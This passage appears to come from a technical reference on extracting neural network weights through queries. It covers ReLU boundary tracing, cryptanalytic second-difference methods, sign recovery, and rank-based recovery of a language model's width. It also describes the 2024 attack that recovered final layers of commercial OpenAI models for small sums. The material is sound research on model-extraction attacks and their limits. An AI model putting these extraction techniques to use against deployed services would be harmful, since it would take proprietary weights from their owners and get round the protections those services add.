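To find the boundaries, Rolnick and Körding search along long random lines for points where the slope of the output changes. They fit a flat surface to the boundary near each point, then check whether the slope also changes far away on that surface. If it does, the boundary belongs to a first-layer unit, and counting these boundaries gives that layer's width. For each remaining point, they follow its boundary to where it crosses known boundaries and measure how it bends there.

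The proof assumes that every switch can be detected from the output. If the second-layer unit in the example were the only one in its layer, the output would be constant wherever that unit is off, and the lines x = 0 and y = 0 would be undetectable there.

### What the outputs cannot determine

Some properties of a network have no effect on its outputs, so no number of queries can reveal them. For example,

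ReLU(2x − 1) = 2·ReLU(x − ½).

Both sides have a kink at x = ½. The kink's position determines the ratio of the constant to the weight, which is −½, but not the size of either. If the next layer multiplies ReLU(2x − 1) by 3, the output has a slope of 6 after the kink. The output would be the same if the unit were ReLU(x − ½) and the next layer multiplied it by 6. In the circle layer at the start of this reference, we could read the weight itself from the slope only because no later layer could rescale the output.

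Reordering the units also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as long as each unit's weights move with it. Rolnick and Körding therefore aim to recover a network only up to the scale and order of its units.

Some networks are more ambiguous than that. The unit ReLU(ReLU(−x) − c·ReLU(x) − 1) computes the same function for every c ≥ 0. When x is positive, the sum inside the outer ReLU is negative, so the unit outputs zero. When x is negative, the term with c is zero. The weight −c therefore can't be recovered from the outputs, but it isn't needed to reproduce the function.

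### Networks tested in 2019

Rolnick and Körding tested their method on networks with random weights, on classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, and on networks trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The recovered weights were very accurate, but the method sometimes missed a small fraction of second-layer weights because the boundaries of the two units that each weight connected did not meet.

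The number of queries used to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its width. Fitting a flat boundary takes about as many queries as the network has inputs, and the number of boundaries a random line crosses is roughly proportional to the number of units. If all layers have the same width, Rolnick and Körding expect the total number of queries to be only slightly larger than the number of weights and constants in the network.

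The constant of proportionality can still be large. In Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, a comparison on two small networks gives the following results. The widths run from the inputs to the output:

| Widths | Method | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 0.0002 |
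| 10, 10, 10, 1 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 0.00000000001 |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | Rolnick and Körding | 34 million | not recovered in ten attempts |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 0.000000000007 |

The newer method had an advantage, because Carlini and colleagues assume that the investigator already knows the architecture.

### Second differences and the problem of signs

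Carlini and colleagues treat weight recovery as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. Their main tool is the second difference of the output f at a point x,

(f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)) / ε,

where ε is a small step. On a straight piece, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other and the result is zero. At a kink, it is the change in slope.

Suppose f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5x, which has a kink at x = 0.5. The outputs at x = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are 2.0, 2.5 and 3.6, so the slope changes by (3.6 + 2.0 − 5.0)/0.1 = 6 at the kink. This is the product of the unit's incoming weight, 2, and its outgoing weight, 3. The term 5x, which stands for the rest of the network, doesn't affect the result. With several inputs, repeating the measurement along each input gives the relative sizes of the unit's incoming weights. After recovering a layer, the investigator can calculate its outputs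 and treat the next layer as the first.

The second difference doesn't show which side of the kink the unit is active on. Replacing ReLU(2x − 1) with ReLU(1 − 2x) would make the unit active to the left of ½ instead of the right, but the second difference would still be 6. The investigator has to determine the overall sign of each unit's weights and bias before moving to the next layer. Carlini and colleagues' general method for this took time that grew exponentially with the number of units. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 has about 10^77.

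Their largest network classified handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer of 128 units, with about 100,000 weights. They recovered it in under an hour with about 3 million queries, and the recovered copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003.

Hamidi (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm*, proposes a method that works without tracing boundaries. It measures the network's slope at sampled points, which gives one flat piece per point, and then looks for the weighted sum of these pieces that best matches the network's output. Hamidi conjectures that, with a penalty on the number of pieces used, the number that remain will equal the width of the first layer, but he neither proves this nor reports experimental results. One reason to doubt it is that the flat pieces correspond to regions, not units, and ten units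 with one straight boundary each can divide a plane into as many as 56 regions.

### The largest networks recovered by 2026

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster way to find the signs. The test network classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had eight hidden layers of 256 units, with about 1.2 million weights and constants. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that the experiments assumed the sizes of the weights were already known and recovered only the signs. In practice, the existing methods for finding those sizes failed beyond the third layer.

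Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. First, ReLUs remove dimensions, as the circle layer does. Measuring all the weights into a deep unit requires varying every unit that feeds it, but near any one input many of those units are off. The team therefore combines measurements from different regions of the input space. Second, kinks from still deeper layers can look like kinks from the layer under investigation, so the team filters out the deeper ones.

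With these changes, they recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight units from outputs alone. For a CIFAR-10 network, this took about 20 hours and more than 700 million queries. They found 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the recovered network had every weight it needed on only 73% of the input space. The two figures differ because about 98% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, while a single missing weight in a later layer can affect many inputs. On a similar network with 16 units per layer, the method stopped at the seventh layer.

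This method could not recover some of the missing weights, however many queries it used. If all of a unit's kinks lie at inputs where an earlier unit is off, they contain no information about the weight between the two. That weight can still affect the network's output at inputs where both units are on.

Other studies do not assume that the investigator knows the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess that a layer has one unit, attempt the recovery, and raise the guess until it fits. A wrong guess has visible effects. For example, if the guess is three too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. The largest network in their main results has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 10 outputs, or about 55,000 weights. They recovered its depth,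 widths and weights with 8 to 14 million queries.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for small convolutional networks. A convolutional unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero outside that patch. The size and spacing of the nonzero patches reveal the layer's design. Unlike Rolnick and Körding's algorithm, the method can also handle max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values.

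| Study | Hidden layers | Size | What the investigator recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | one of 128 units | 100,000 | all weights |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | eight of 256 units | 1.2 million | signs only |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | eight of 8 units | 25,000 | all weights needed on 73% of the input space |
| Shen and colleagues | two of 64 units | 55,000 | architecture and all weights |

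These networks are tiny next to language models with billions of weights. Most of the attacks also need the network's complete numerical outputs, which is another obstacle, although *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) tests a version that uses only the predicted category, on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units.

The attacks also need very precise arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically rely on 64-bit numbers, while many larger models use 16-bit numbers. In the example above, a step of 0.0001 changes the sum of outputs by 0.0006. Those outputs are around 2.5, where neighbouring numbers in a common 16-bit format are about 0.002 apart, so rounding would hide the kink. A longer step would change the sum more, but in a big network it would also cross other units' kinks. Rolnick and Körding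 note that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method, for much the same reason.

Finally, many language models have no kinks to find, because their activation functions are smooth, as Nikolaou and colleagues found.

### A language model's width from the rank of its scores

A language model's width, the length of its hidden vector h, is much easier to obtain. In its last step, the model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, with about 128,000 tokens against a width of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

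Suppose that a model has five tokens and a hidden vector of width 2, h = (a, b), and that its matrix gives the scores

(a, b, a + b, a − b, 2a + b).

The hidden vector (1, 0) produces the scores (1, 0, 1, 1, 2), and (0, 1) produces (0, 1, 1, −1, 1). Every other list of scores is a combination of these two. The hidden vector (3, 2), for example, produces (3, 2, 5, 1, 8), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Each list has five coordinates, but all the lists are combinations of the same two, so they lie in a plane.

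Someone who sees only the scores can therefore find the width by collecting many lists and calculating the rank of the table they form, which is the number of independent directions among the lists. Here the rank reaches 2 and stays there however many prompts they try. Rounding adds small variations in other directions, so in practice they look for a sharp drop in variance from one direction to the next. The rank can't exceed the width, but it can fall short if the hidden vectors have no component in some direction, so it is strictly a lower bound.

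The scores also determine W, but only up to an invertible linear change of the hidden coordinates, because a matching change to W leaves the scores the same. For example, W can be doubled if every hidden vector is halved. This ambiguity is larger than in a ReLU layer because there is no ReLU between the hidden vector and the scores. In a ReLU layer, only the order and scale of the units are undetermined.

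In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this idea to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The services didn't return complete lists of scores, but some let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities, which was enough to reconstruct the lists. The researchers recovered the final matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their services to make the attack harder. The attack recovered only the last layer, and the width alone doesn't show how many layers a model has or what they do.

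### Why having the weights is not an explanation

Recovering all of a network's weights would give outsiders the same access that researchers already have to open models, but that access doesn't by itself show how a model works. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, but Engels and colleagues didn't describe its circles of weekdays and months until 2024. The Llama models' weights are also public, and it is still unclear whether these models use such a circle to add days. Even with full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues first had to find out which quantities to look for.

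Weights specify every multiplication a network performs, but not what the numbers stand for or which multiplications matter for a given answer. The size of a single weight can be meaningless by itself. An incoming weight of 2 followed by an outgoing weight of 3 has the same effect as 1 followed by 6, so an explanation based on the incoming weight being large depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

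Copying a network's behaviour reveals even less about its mechanism. The larger of two numbers x and y equals both y + ReLU(x − y) and x + ReLU(y − x). The ReLU is on when x is larger in the first formula and when y is larger in the second, so switching it off would change the answer for opposite sets of inputs.

Agreement on a sample of predictions is even weaker evidence. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combine weight recovery with training a copy on the original network's predicted labels, and they caution that matching predictions do not identify the parameters. Even with access to gradients and hidden activations, their search found none of the units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic ReLU network, though it found 51 to 57 with leaky ReLUs.

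If a recovered network differs from the original only in the order and scale of its units, experiments on it apply directly to the original, because each unit is on for the same inputs in both. Outsiders could then test claims about a closed model, such as the account of how Haiku counts characters, by repeating the interventions on the recovered network, though they would still need a hypothesis about which quantity to change.
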